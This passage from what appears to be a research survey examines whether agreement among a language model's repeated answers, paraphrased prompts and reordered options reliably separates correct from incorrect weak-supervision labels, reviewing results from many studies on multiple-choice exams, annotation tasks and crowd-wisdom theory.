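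Estimating the two parts takes several answers per prompt, because with few answers, chance differences between prompts look like an effect of the prompt. For the guesser in the table, five answers to each order give an average estimate of 0.06 nats of mutual information, although the true value is zero. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) allowed for this in *Mapping from Meaning* when they measured how much of the spread in a model's answers lay between paraphrases. With two paraphrases and six answers to each, they expected about 17% even if wording had no effect. On trivia questions they measured 34% for the base version of Llama 2 and 38% for the chat version.

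Disagreement between prompts can also come from ambiguity in the question. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) added different clarifications to an input and used the same decomposition to measure how ambiguous the input was. A paraphrase can resolve an ambiguity by accident, and the answers then differ because the original question has no single correct label. Filtering out such an item does no harm, but the disagreement doesn't show that the supervisor is unreliable.

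### Paraphrases

Researchers usually make paraphrases by asking a language model to reword the question or the instructions. If a label changes when the prompt is reworded, it depended on the original wording.

Current models' labels still change when the prompt is reworded. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), the model gemini-3.1-flash-lite labelled work tasks as exposed or not exposed to automation. Another model rewrote the instructions three times, changing the wording, sentence structure and order of sections but keeping the definitions and numerical thresholds. On a sample of 1,000 tasks, the new labels matched the original ones 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of the time. Some of these changes may be ordinary sampling variation, but they give an idea of how many labels depend on the phrasing of one prompt. Instructions for grading can vary just as much. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026)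 compared paraphrased prompts for models that grade other models' output, and found that they differed in the role they gave the judge, the grammatical form of the instruction and the layout of the criteria, among other things.

The main danger of paraphrasing is that it can change the question's meaning. *Just rephrase it!* (Yang, Chen and Pitas, 2024) includes an example of this but does not comment on the problem. The original question is which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food, and the options are teeth, saliva, enzymes in the stomach and enzymes in the small intestine. Mistral-7B rewrote it as a longer question about which organ or region starts these changes "through enzyme secretion". The added phrase mentions enzymes, as do two of the wrong options. If it makes the model more likely to choose them, the disagreement reflects the paraphrase more than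 the reliability of the original label.

Yang and colleagues tested four kinds of rewriting: replacing words with synonyms, restructuring the sentence, paraphrasing more freely, and adding detail to the question. They used Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 2 on three sets of multiple-choice science questions. Each model rewrote the questions itself, without seeing the options, and then answered ten rewritten versions of each question. The researchers used those ten answers to find the majority answer and calculate an agreement score.

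With greedy decoding, this score had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.95, depending on the model, dataset and kind of rewriting. The baseline's AUROC was 0.5 because it gave every answer the same confidence. This comparison shows that the agreement carries information, but not whether rewriting is better than resampling. Yang and colleagues also tested that, drawing each token from the 40 most probable ones with and without rewriting. The table gives the results on OpenBookQA, one of the three question sets, with ranges covering the four kinds of rewriting.

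| Model | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, rewritten | AUROC, original wording | AUROC, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.64 | 0.45–0.58 | 0.64 | 0.79–0.82 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.41 | 0.31–0.41 | 0.62 | 0.70–0.72 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.43 | 0.35–0.37 | 0.72 | 0.57–0.71 |

Rewriting the questions raised the smaller Llama model's AUROC and lowered the larger one's on all three question sets. Accuracy usually fell. Yang and colleagues suggest that some rewritten questions may have lost their meaning completely.

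The loss of accuracy also makes the gains in AUROC hard to interpret, because the two scores rank different sets of labels. A garbled question tends to produce scattered answers and a wrong majority answer. These errors are easy to detect, so adding them can raise the AUROC without improving any label. A safer procedure is to take the label from the original prompt and use the paraphrases only to score it.

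Yang and colleagues also offer a theory of why paraphrasing works with greedy decoding. They treat each paraphrase as adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the question. They prove that, if there are two possible answers and the noise follows a logistic distribution with a scale of one, the share of paraphrases that produce an answer equals the probability the model gives that answer for an average wording. Under these assumptions, paraphrasing is a substitute for sampling, which is useful when a provider hides the probabilities and offers only deterministic answers. It averages out the effects of individual wordings but provides no information beyond the model's own probabilities.

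### Option order and option labels

Reordering the options, as Guo and Yang did, takes less work than paraphrasing and can't change the meaning of most questions, though options such as "all of the above" are an exception. A common scheme is to ask a question with *K* options *K* times, moving every option along one place each time, so that each option appears once in every position. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) uses this scheme and defines the flip rate as the share of items for which the content of the chosen option changes. Calculating the flip rate requires no true labels.

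Reordering the options exposes a model's preference for a position or a letter. An option's position and letter normally change together, so separating the two preferences requires another variant that keeps the order and changes only the option labels. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites earlier work that identifies the letters A to D as one main cause of the bias. It also cites Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, who found accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75% when they reordered options and conjectured that order matters when a model is unsure between its top two or three choices.

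A model's answers can agree under one option order but change when the options are reordered. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found that agreement on hard science questions was high but only weakly related to correctness. In a control experiment, it reordered the options of 48 graduate-level questions with four options each, and drew 50 answers per question from gpt-4.1-mini and from gpt-4.1 under the original order and each of two random permutations. The content of the majority answer was stable across permutations for only 35% of questions with gpt-4.1-mini and 56% with gpt-4.1. Majorities of 50 answers rarely change by chance unless the vote is close, so sampling noise probably explains only a small part of the instability.

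Both models also chose the letter D only about 15 or 16% of the time, whichever answer it stood for, compared with 25% for an even spread. Accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for gpt-4.1-mini and from 46% to 39% for gpt-4.1, although there were so few questions that the confidence intervals overlap.

Stronger models answering easier questions seem far less sensitive to option order. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options of 1,037 questions from law-school admission tests changed 0.5 to 6.2% of the answers of frontier models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Small models changed 25 to 30% of their answers. But they switched from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right, and the paper attributes these changes to randomness in the answers.

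That explanation is plausible, because a model that gives its preferred answer 85% of the time would change at least a quarter of its answers between two runs of the same prompt. But equal gains and losses don't prove it, since a preference for one letter would also help on some shuffled questions and hurt on others. The paper therefore also tests whether the models used the letters evenly, and reports no significant imbalance.

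Option order can affect answers even when a model has no favourite letter. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) gave models questions with 20 options. Shuffling all the options changed 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 11.0% of Gemma 4 12B's, mostly moving them among three leading candidates. Shuffling only the other 17 options, while these three kept their positions and letters, still changed 15.3% and 6.0% of the answers. A clean measure of the effect of order is how many more answers change when the options move than when the original prompt is run again.

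Accuracy also affects how much sensitivity to option order a test can detect. If a model answers a question correctly in every order, its answer never flips, so a low flip rate may only mean that the questions were easy. *Bits or permutations?* cites Tamba (2026), who studied four commercial models and could detect position bias only where base accuracy was roughly 60 to 95%. Weak supervisors are useful mainly on questions they sometimes get wrong, so they may show more bias than frontier models' results suggest.

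### Few-shot examples and format

A few-shot prompt shows the supervisor a few solved examples before the question. Researchers make variants by drawing different examples from a labelled pool or reordering the same ones. Four examples have 24 possible orders and eight have 40,320, so researchers test only some of them. These variants reveal when a supervisor's answers depend on the labels or order of the examples instead of on the new question.

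*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) found that reordering the same few-shot examples could take early large models such as GPT-3 from nearly the best known accuracy to random guessing. This happened in models of all sizes and with different sets of examples, and a good order for one model did not carry over to another. *Order Matters* (2025) reports that *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao and colleagues, 2021) found that order alone could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. *Order Matters* also tries to separate the effect of order from the effect of which examples are chosen. It reports that strong examples often give weak results in a poor order, and that orders that work well everywhere are hard to find.

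Poor orders are also the main reason this variant fails. Suppose a supervisor answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time with good orders and 50% of the time with bad ones. If half of the orders are bad, its expected share of correct answers is only 70%. Bad orders therefore lower agreement on easy items and make them harder to distinguish from difficult ones. To find good orders without extra labels, Lu and colleagues had the model generate artificial test inputs and chose orders according to the entropy of its predictions on them.

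Replacing the examples changes the information in the prompt, so the two prompts are no longer equivalent. One set may illustrate a rare case that the other omits. Using a second set also requires more labelled examples, which may be scarce where weak labels are needed.

Format variants change how a prompt is presented but keep its words. The best-known study, by Sclar and colleagues (2023), found that changing capital letters to lower case or altering the spaces between fields could change a model's responses dramatically, according to Cox and colleagues. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) lists related findings, including models that lose accuracy when the prompt contains irrelevant text or when useful information appears in a different place. A format variant fails if it also changes how the supervisor writes its answer, so that the extraction program can no longer read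 it. The missing answers may then look like disagreement. Recent measurements of format alone are harder to find than those of option order. The rewritten instructions in *Global Automation Atlas* changed the order of sections along with the wording, so the effect of format can't be separated out.

### New prompts or more samples

Prompt variation can be combined with sampling. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*, ask the original question $x_0$ and *k* variants of it, and score the original answer $y_0$ by its similarity to the others:

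$$c = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, s(y_0, y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}.$$

Here $s(y_0, y_i)$ is the similarity between two answers, and the weight $w_i$ is the similarity between the variant and the original question, so less similar paraphrases count less. With equal weights and exact matching, *c* is the share of variants that return the original answer. The variants can be paraphrases, copies with meaningless additions such as extra question marks, or prompts with a different system message (the general instructions that precede a conversation). The method can also change the temperature.

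In one example, GPT-3 answered "No" with a probability of 92% when asked whether Jay-Z would turn 60 before Kendrick Lamar, although the correct answer is "Yes". Two of four paraphrases produced "Yes" and the other two "No", so the score fell to 0.5. Resampling the original prompt would have given a score close to 1. The lower score marks the label as doubtful, but a majority vote would still choose "No", which has three of the five votes when the original answer is included.

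Across five language models and four sets of questions, Gao and colleagues reduced calibration error by 50% on average compared with other methods, including sampling from one prompt. The benefit levelled off at about five variants. They credit the perturbations, but these included temperature changes, and raising the temperature reduced calibration error by itself. They also chose the settings for each model and dataset using just 30 items with true answers, but someone with only weak labels might have none.

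Cox and colleagues isolated the effect of wording better by keeping the total number of answers fixed. They compared six answers to one wording with one answer to each of six paraphrases, and also compared different ways of dividing 12 answers among wordings. For GPT-3.5 on trivia questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.76 with one wording to 0.80 with six. Twelve answers to one wording also gave 0.80, so using six paraphrases roughly halved the number of answers needed for that score, though the paraphrases also had to be written. Dividing 12 answers among four paraphrases gave 0.83. On questions from real web searches, the gains were smaller, from 0.60 to 0.62 with six answers.

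The benefit depended on how the model had been trained. On the trivia questions, with 12 answers and a measure based on how much the answers differ in meaning, using six wordings instead of one raised the AUROC of Llama 2's chat version from 0.79 to 0.84. The base version, which had no chat training, rose only from 0.875 to 0.881. Cox and colleagues suggest that chat training makes models more sensitive to wording. All their models are several years old, so the gain may differ for current ones.

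A newer comparison is less favourable to paraphrasing. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested four models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, on three sets of free-form questions. Each method used five answers per question. SPUQ had an average AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.761 for semantic entropy and 0.783 for the best method that resampled one prompt.

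The results behind these averages vary widely. For GPT-5-mini on trivia, SPUQ scored 0.786, ahead of all nine resampling methods, the best of which scored 0.764. For the small model Qwen3-4B on questions about a supplied passage, SPUQ scored only 0.705, against 0.778 for the best resampling method. The methods also differ in how they compare answers, so this study, unlike Cox and colleagues' experiment, doesn't isolate the value of new prompts. Together, the two studies suggest that a few paraphrases are often more useful than the same number of extra samples, but that the choice of scoring rule can matter just as much.

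### Errors that survive every variant

Changing one part of a prompt tests only whether the answer depends on that part. Yang and colleagues rewrote the questions but left the options in the same order, so a supervisor that always picked option A would have had perfect agreement across all ten versions. Changing the option order along with the wording would reveal this bias.

Changing the prompt, like resampling, can't expose an error that every answer repeats. A supervisor trained on text with Sydney as the capital of Australia may answer "Sydney" in both option orders and under every paraphrase, which would make both parts of the entropy zero.

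*One Bias Score, Two Factors* calls an item stable-wrong if the answer is wrong under every rotation of the options. Subtracting the flip rate from the error rate in one order gives a lower limit on the share of such items. If a supervisor is 70% accurate in one order and changes its answer on 10% of items when the options rotate, at least 20% of all items must be stable-wrong, which is two thirds of its errors in that order. Averaging over orders can make a wrong answer look more dependable. *Bits or permutations?* cites results from 41 model versions on 12 benchmarks, in which averaging each order with its reverse made answers more consistent, partly because the models settled on the same wrong option.

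## How well agreement separates correct from incorrect labels

Errors that every answer repeats matter more if they are common. Kaihua Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* measures how often high agreement accompanies a wrong answer on two sets of hard questions, GPQA Diamond and AIME. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME is an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

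The data came from 53 students on a graduate computer science course. Each student compared two set-ups on the same questions, drawing 50 answers per question from each at temperature 1. This produced 265,000 answers to 394 questions. The students used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano (small), gpt-4.1-mini (mid-sized) and gpt-4.1 (full). In one comparison, gpt-4.1-mini answered with and without step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought). The table gives error rates for GPQA. For both sets, it also gives the rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was correct.

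| Set-up | Wrong labels, all GPQA results | Share of results with agreement of 0.8 or more | Wrong labels among these | Rank correlation, GPQA | Rank correlation, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 60% | 50% | 50% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| gpt-4.1-mini, compared with nano | 49% | 67% | 43% | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| gpt-4.1-mini, without chain of thought | 48% | 59% | 39% | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| gpt-4.1-mini, with chain of thought | 42% | 59% | 28% | 0.38 | 0.58 |
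| gpt-4.1-mini, compared with gpt-4.1 | 48% | 62% | 36% | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| gpt-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% | 0.20 | 0.31 |

All 12 correlations are positive, and chance is an unlikely explanation for any of them, even allowing for the number of tests. But they are weak. Dropping every GPQA label with agreement below 0.8 would cut gpt-4.1-mini's error rate from 42% to 28% when it reasons step by step, at the cost of 41% of the labels. The same filter would discard 23% of gpt-4.1's labels and only reduce its error rate from 52% to 48%. (The 95% confidence interval for the last figure runs from 40% to 56%.)

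On the same GPQA questions, gpt-4.1 had higher average agreement than gpt-4.1-mini (0.89 versus 0.82), but its majority answers were slightly less accurate. The students had not recorded which model versions they used, so Ding repeated the comparison with fixed versions on 48 questions. Average agreement was again 0.89 and 0.82, and both models were right 48% of the time. The correlation was again lower for gpt-4.1, though by too little to rule out chance.

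Many of gpt-4.1's errors also recurred from one student to the next. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every student who ran the model got agreement of at least 0.8 with at most 30% of the answers correct. Each question had only two or three runs on average, but the students wrote their own prompts, so the wording of a single prompt can't explain the pattern.

Several things limit how far these figures apply to weak labels. The students may have shared code, and the answer key may be wrong for a few GPQA questions, in which case correct labels would be counted as errors. The models date from 2025, and none had special training to reason before answering. The questions are very hard for these models, which leaves more errors among the high-agreement labels than an easier set would.

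### Comparison with other signs of confidence

Ding compared agreement with stated confidence and P(True) on 50 GPQA questions answered by gpt-4.1-mini. Stated confidence is how confident the supervisor says it is when asked, and P(True) is the probability it gives to the word "True" when shown its own answer. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). The intervals are wide (0.05 to 0.57 for agreement), so a larger test could easily produce a different order.

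The ranking of the methods also depends on the measure. Averaged over all levels of coverage, selecting labels by agreement gave an error rate of 44%, and selecting them by P(True) gave 41%. Stated confidence gave 30%, but only on the 39 questions for which the program could extract a number, and these were a favourable subset. On AIME, the program could extract a number for only three of 50 questions, and P(True) had a correlation of only 0.12.

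Averaging the rankings from these signals gave an error rate of 37% and a calibration error of 0.13, compared with 0.30 for agreement alone. The better calibration may be partly an artefact, because ranks scaled from 0 to 1 average one half, which is close to this model's accuracy on GPQA.

### Errors shared across providers

Ding gave 48 of the GPQA questions to three Claude models from Anthropic, ten times each, to see whether the pattern was specific to OpenAI's models. The largest, Opus 4.7, had agreement of at least 0.8 on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those majority answers were wrong. Agreement separated correct from incorrect answers much better for the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6, which had a rank correlation of 0.74, against 0.44 for Opus, and errors in only 20% of its high-agreement answers. Sonnet was also more accurate overall, by only two or three questions. The smallest model,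 Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of 0.29, and 43% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Ding could not control the temperature or switch off the models' internal reasoning, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for gpt-4.1.

The two companies' models also tended to make the same mistakes. Of 46 questions that both families had answered, gpt-4.1 and Sonnet were both wrong on 14, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of these. Given how often each model picked each letter when wrong, chance would produce about five matches. Haiku and gpt-4.1 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 15 questions they both got wrong, again about twice the number expected by chance. Opus and gpt-4.1 did so on six of 12, which could be chance.

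All four models got the same six questions wrong. On one of them, every model answered D although the key gives B, so the key may be wrong. Shared training data or common misconceptions could explain the other errors they share. Whatever the cause, agreement between models from different companies is weaker evidence than agreement between independent judges would be.

### Free-form answers and database queries

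Agreement separates correct from incorrect labels better on some easier tasks. In *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that correct answers resemble a model's other answers more than wrong ones do. Their eight datasets covered answering questions, summarising articles and translating questions into the database language SQL. For each item they drew 30 answers, five at each of six temperatures, and measured each pair's similarity by word overlap.

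They tested three versions of the hypothesis:

- **Sim-Correct:** a correct answer is more similar to the other correct answers than a wrong answer is.
- **Sim-Separate:** correct answers are more similar to each other than wrong answers are to each other.
- **Sim-Any:** a correct answer is more similar to all the other answers, right or wrong, than a wrong answer is.

The average difference was in the predicted direction for all three versions on all eight datasets. Only Sim-Any gives a score that someone can calculate without true labels, and the evidence for it was the weakest of the three. It fails on items where most of the answers are the same wrong answer.

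Xiao and colleagues scored each answer by its average similarity to the others. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.85 for questions about a supplied passage, 0.80 for trivia and 0.74 to 0.76 for SQL, depending on how they averaged. The average probability of the answer's tokens gave AUROCs of 0.75, 0.74 and 0.62 on the same tasks, and P(True) gave even lower ones.

The results for questions may somewhat overstate how well agreement identifies correct answers, because the researchers used word overlap to measure both agreement and correctness. They report that changing the threshold for correctness made little difference, but a quirk of word overlap could still affect both measurements. The SQL results avoid this problem because the researchers checked correctness by running each query and looking at what it returned.

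### Why the strength of the signal varies

Part of the variation comes from the share of labels that are correct. This share, *q*, limits how large a rank correlation can be. If no two items have the same agreement,

$$\rho = (2 \times \mathrm{AUROC} - 1)\sqrt{3q(1-q)}.$$

The formula gives gpt-4.1 in Ding's results an AUROC of about 0.62 on GPQA, where 48% of its majority answers were correct, and 0.74 on AIME, where 17% were. The correlations of 0.20 and 0.31 understate this difference. The highest correlation in the audit, 0.59 for gpt-4.1-mini on AIME, corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.87. Ties would lower these AUROCs slightly.

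Base accuracy also affects how many errors remain after filtering. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* describes a test in which four models answered 237 questions twice. DeepSeek V3 gave the same answer both times on 206 questions, and 93% of those answers were correct. Sider Fusion did so on 169, and only 75% were correct. Some separation is inevitable in a test like this because two different answers to a question with one correct option can't both be right. Accuracy averaged over the two attempts therefore can't exceed 50% on the questions where the answer changed.

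The number of possible answers also matters, because wrong answers to a four-option GPQA question often coincide by chance, while an AIME question has 999 possible wrong answers. In every set-up Ding tested, the correlation was higher on AIME than on GPQA, although the subjects also differ and a preference for certain answer letters inflates agreement on GPQA.

Agreement still gives some signal when questions have only four options. *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* reports on 7,200 four-option questions, pooled over several models and datasets, with five samples for each. The samples contained an average of 2.25 different answers when the majority answer was correct and 2.91 when it was wrong, compared with 3.05 expected from random guessing. The two groups overlap a good deal, and an effect of this size would give an AUROC of about 0.74 if the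 counts were normally distributed. Only 15% of the correct majority answers were unanimous, so requiring unanimity would discard most of the correct labels.

Stronger models often have agreement scores that are nearly all close to 1, so the scores can't rank the items. In *Performance of large language models on sleep medicine certification examination*, each model answered every question three times, and in 95.8% of cases it was right all three times or wrong all three times. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave three identical answers on 94.2% of the questions and was wrong every time on only five, compared with 57 for Llama 3. Gemini's unanimous labels were good because the model was good at the task, and agreement could add little information about which labels were correct.

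More consistent models tended to be more accurate in the nursing and sleep medicine exams, but consistency is still not a safe way to choose a supervisor. Ding's results for gpt-4.1 are one counterexample. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) studied a different kind of consistency, which is whether a model, when judging its own output, confirms that it meets the criterion it was asked to satisfy. Among ten models, the more consistent ones reproduced more of the clinical mistakes that doctors had identified.

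Post-training, which turns a raw language model into a chat assistant, may also make agreement a weaker signal. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) tested prompts whose text determines how a model should divide probability between the valid answers. The chat versions put far too much probability on one answer. Their entropy averaged 42 to 55% of the correct level, depending on the dataset, much lower than that of the versions without chat training. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that training on instructions generally made models' probabilities less calibrated, and that longer training usually made this worse.

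Ding suggests, as a conjecture, that post-training made gpt-4.1 repeat one answer more often without making that answer more likely to be right. The audit doesn't compare any model before and after post-training, and the conjecture doesn't explain why gpt-4.1 would be affected more than gpt-4.1-mini.

The trivia experiments by Cox and colleagues come closer to a direct test. The spread of answers to a single wording of a question separated right from wrong answers better for the base version of Llama 2 than for the chat version. Xiao and colleagues also found weaker support for their hypotheses in a model finetuned to write SQL than in one given only a few examples. They suggest that finetuning makes wrong answers less varied, but they compared two different models, so finetuning may not be the reason. Whether finetuning has this effect matters for weak-to-strong training because Burns and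 colleagues made their weak supervisors by finetuning.

### Labelling texts

Weak supervisors often have to judge texts, and researchers then treat human labels as correct. In *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023) had GPT-4 redo 27 yes-or-no labelling tasks from published social science research. The model labelled each text at least seven times at a temperature of 0.6. Its answers were unanimous for 85.1% of the texts, and these labels were 19.4 percentage points more accurate than the rest.

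Most of the errors were probably among the unanimous labels. Average accuracy across the tasks was 85.5%. If that average holds for the pooled labels, about 88% of the unanimous labels and 69% of the others were correct. Keeping only the unanimous labels would then lower the error rate from 14.5% to about 11.6%, and roughly two thirds of the errors would remain. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2024), which repeats these results, recommends that people review the texts with inconsistent labels. Under the same assumption, they would find about a third of the errors by reading 15% of the texts.

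In *CoAnnotating* (2023), Li, Shi and colleagues found more of the doubtful labels by varying the prompt than by repeating the same one. They asked GPT-3.5 to label up to about 1,000 texts from each of six datasets, on tasks such as identifying a news story's topic or a tweet's stance on abortion. They put each text into seven types of prompt, including a true-or-false question, a multiple-choice question and a leading question that suggested an answer. On all six datasets, the labels matched human labels less often as the researchers included items whose answers varied more across the prompts, as measured by entropy.

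Repeating one prompt seven times was much less informative, since most texts had an entropy of zero. Stated confidence was unreliable. On one dataset, 94.3% of the scores were between 0.8 and 1, and on another, the labels with higher confidence were worse. The leading question complicates the comparison, because its suggestion may change the model's answer even on a text the model would otherwise label correctly.

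Li and colleagues also trained a classifier on a mixture of human and GPT-3.5 labels. In one task, which was to judge whether a word's meaning had changed between two tweets, GPT-3.5 labelled 40% of the tweet pairs. The classifier's macro F1, a score that balances missed labels against false ones, was 56.9 when those pairs were selected by entropy across different prompts, 53.5 when they were selected by entropy across repeats of one prompt, and 53.2 when they were selected at random. But when GPT-3.5 supplied 60% of the labels in a task of classifying questions by type, random selection did slightly better than entropy across prompts.

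Other studies show how far stability can exceed accuracy. In *Science or advocacy?*, a language model classified 200 abstracts three times, and the runs agreed with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.90 to 0.98. Its kappa with individual human reviewers was lower, at 0.77 to 0.88. *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025) reports that two runs of a Llama model agreed almost perfectly with each other (0.99 on a similar scale) but much less with crowd workers. The paper treats this as possible evidence that the crowd's labels are noisy, but a model that repeated its own errors would produce the same result.

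Agreement across runs also varies with the label. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) labelled descriptions of people's thoughts for patterns of distorted thinking. At its most consistent, GPT-4 gave over 90% of the texts at least one label that appeared in all five runs. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, GPT-5-mini rated possible sources of bias in published studies. Its five ratings were identical in 62% of cases, but this varied from 32% to 90% depending on the type of bias. Taking a majority vote had little effect on performance.

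Prompt wording had a larger effect in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (Liu, 2026), which tested 20 equivalent prompts at temperature zero. GPT-4o mini classified 500 questions by the type of answer they called for, and its accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% depending on the prompt. Voting over ten prompts raised average accuracy by about 9%.

Liu found more agreement when models rated the truth of political claims on a six-level scale, and concluded that labels based on knowledge are more stable. But Liu's formula for graded labels gives partial credit for near misses, so two raters choosing levels at random would score 0.61, compared with 0.17 if only exact matches counted.

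Disagreement between labels can come from ambiguous texts or instructions. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 language models and three doctoral students label 100 texts for each of 14 political science tasks. The models disagreed most on the texts that the students also disagreed on. When the researchers clarified a vague set of instructions, agreement rose among people and between people and models. Some labels counted as errors in labelling studies may therefore be defensible readings that differ from the dataset's label.

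Few labels with high agreement were wrong in one commercial task. In *SynthAVE* (2026), an expert checked 400 product-attribute labels on which a labelling system and a majority of several models had agreed. The expert rejected 3.0% and was unsure about another 1.5%. The expert saw the majority's verdict before judging each label, which may have made rejection less likely.

### Results by type of task

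| Task | Study | Repeats per item | Source of variation | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate science, four options | *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* | 50 | Sampling | Rank correlation with a correct majority | 0.20–0.38 |
| Competition mathematics | *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* | 50 | Sampling | Rank correlation with a correct majority | 0.31–0.59 |
| Medical questions, four options | *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* | 5 | Sampling | Number of different answers | 2.25 if majority correct, 2.91 if wrong |
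| Nursing exam | *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* | 2 | Repeated attempts | Accuracy of repeated answers | 75–93% |
| Trivia and questions about a passage | Xiao and colleagues | 30 | Sampling at six temperatures | AUROC | 0.80–0.85 |
| SQL queries | Xiao and colleagues | 30 | Sampling at six temperatures | AUROC | 0.74–0.76 |
| Yes-or-no social science labels | Pangakis and colleagues | At least 7 | Sampling | Accuracy of unanimous labels compared with the rest | 19.4 points higher |
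| Topic, similarity, stance and conversation labels | Li and colleagues | 7 | Type of prompt | Match with human labels | Falls as entropy rises on all six datasets |
| Question types | Liu | 20 | Wording | Accuracy of single prompts (GPT-4o mini) | 55–81% |
| Classifying abstracts | *Science or advocacy?* | 3 | Repeated runs | Cohen's kappa | 0.90–0.98 between runs, 0.77–0.88 with individual reviewers |
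| Ratings of bias in studies | *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* | 5 | Repeated runs | Share of identical ratings | 62%, with little effect from voting |
| Political texts | Nakamura and colleagues | 13 | Different models | Where models disagree | Mostly on texts that also divide people |
| Product attributes | *SynthAVE* | Several | Different models | Labels an expert rejected | 3.0% |

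## Stable wrong answers and what agreement cannot detect

Suppose a weak supervisor answers "yes" nine times out of ten on each of two items, and "yes" is correct for one and wrong for the other. Any score computed only from the answers, such as agreement or semantic entropy, will be the same for both items, so a filter based on that score will keep both labels or drop both.

This argument doesn't show how often such pairs occur. If 90% of the items with this split have correct majority answers, agreement is still a useful guide on average. True labels for similar items would reveal that rate, but not which of the two labels is wrong. Identifying the wrong label requires information that differs between the two items, such as the supervisor's internal activations, its answers to other prompts or the answers of a different supervisor.

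### What can break the tie

Knowing how confident each respondent is may not be enough to identify the correct answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes two questions on which an ideal crowd votes in the same proportions and with the same confidence, although the correct answers are opposite. The questions are whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). In the paper's model, everyone starts with the same odds, receives one piece of private evidence and votes accordingly. People also know what share would vote "yes" if the statement were true and what share would do so if it were false.

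| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| Starting probability of "yes" | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Share voting "yes" if the statement is true | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Share voting "yes" if it is false | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Actual share voting "yes" | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of "no" voters | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| "Yes" votes predicted by "yes" voters | 6/7 | 1/2 |
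| "Yes" votes predicted by "no" voters | 5/7 | 1/4 |

The confidence figures come from Bayes' rule. For a "yes" voter on Philadelphia, the calculation is

$$\frac{\frac{7}{12} \times \frac{20}{21}}{\frac{7}{12} \times \frac{20}{21} + \frac{5}{12} \times \frac{2}{3}} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

No rule based on votes and confidence can be right on both questions, but people's predictions of the vote differ. On Philadelphia, both groups expect more "yes" votes than there are, and on Columbia both expect fewer, so choosing the answer that is more popular than predicted gives the right answer to both. Across 490 real items, including state capitals, skin lesions and art prices, this rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It can't correct a unanimous error, though, because an answer that nobody gives can't be more popular than predicted.

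Answers to other prompts may not separate stable right answers from stable wrong ones either. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) states a condition under which changing the input does not help for image classifiers. Suppose that, among images with the same original output, the way the output shifts when the image changes is unrelated to whether the original answer was correct. Then no score that includes those shifts can have a higher AUROC than the best score based on the original output alone. By the same logic, paraphrasing a question adds information only if a supervisor's right and wrong answers change differently when the question is reworded.

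High agreement on a wrong label also requires one particular wrong answer to attract most of the votes. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, turn this into a threshold. Let $P(a)$ be the supervisor's probability of giving answer *a*, let $a^*$ be the correct answer, and suppose that no single wrong answer gets more than a fraction 1/*L* of the total probability of being wrong:

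$$\max_{a \ne a^*} P(a) \le \frac{1 - P(a^*)}{L}.$$

A wrong majority answer then has a probability of at most 1/*L*. For example, if the two most likely wrong answers are always equally likely, *L* is at least 2, and agreement above one half guarantees a correct label, apart from sampling error. If all the errors on an item are the same, *L* is 1 and no level of agreement guarantees a correct label.

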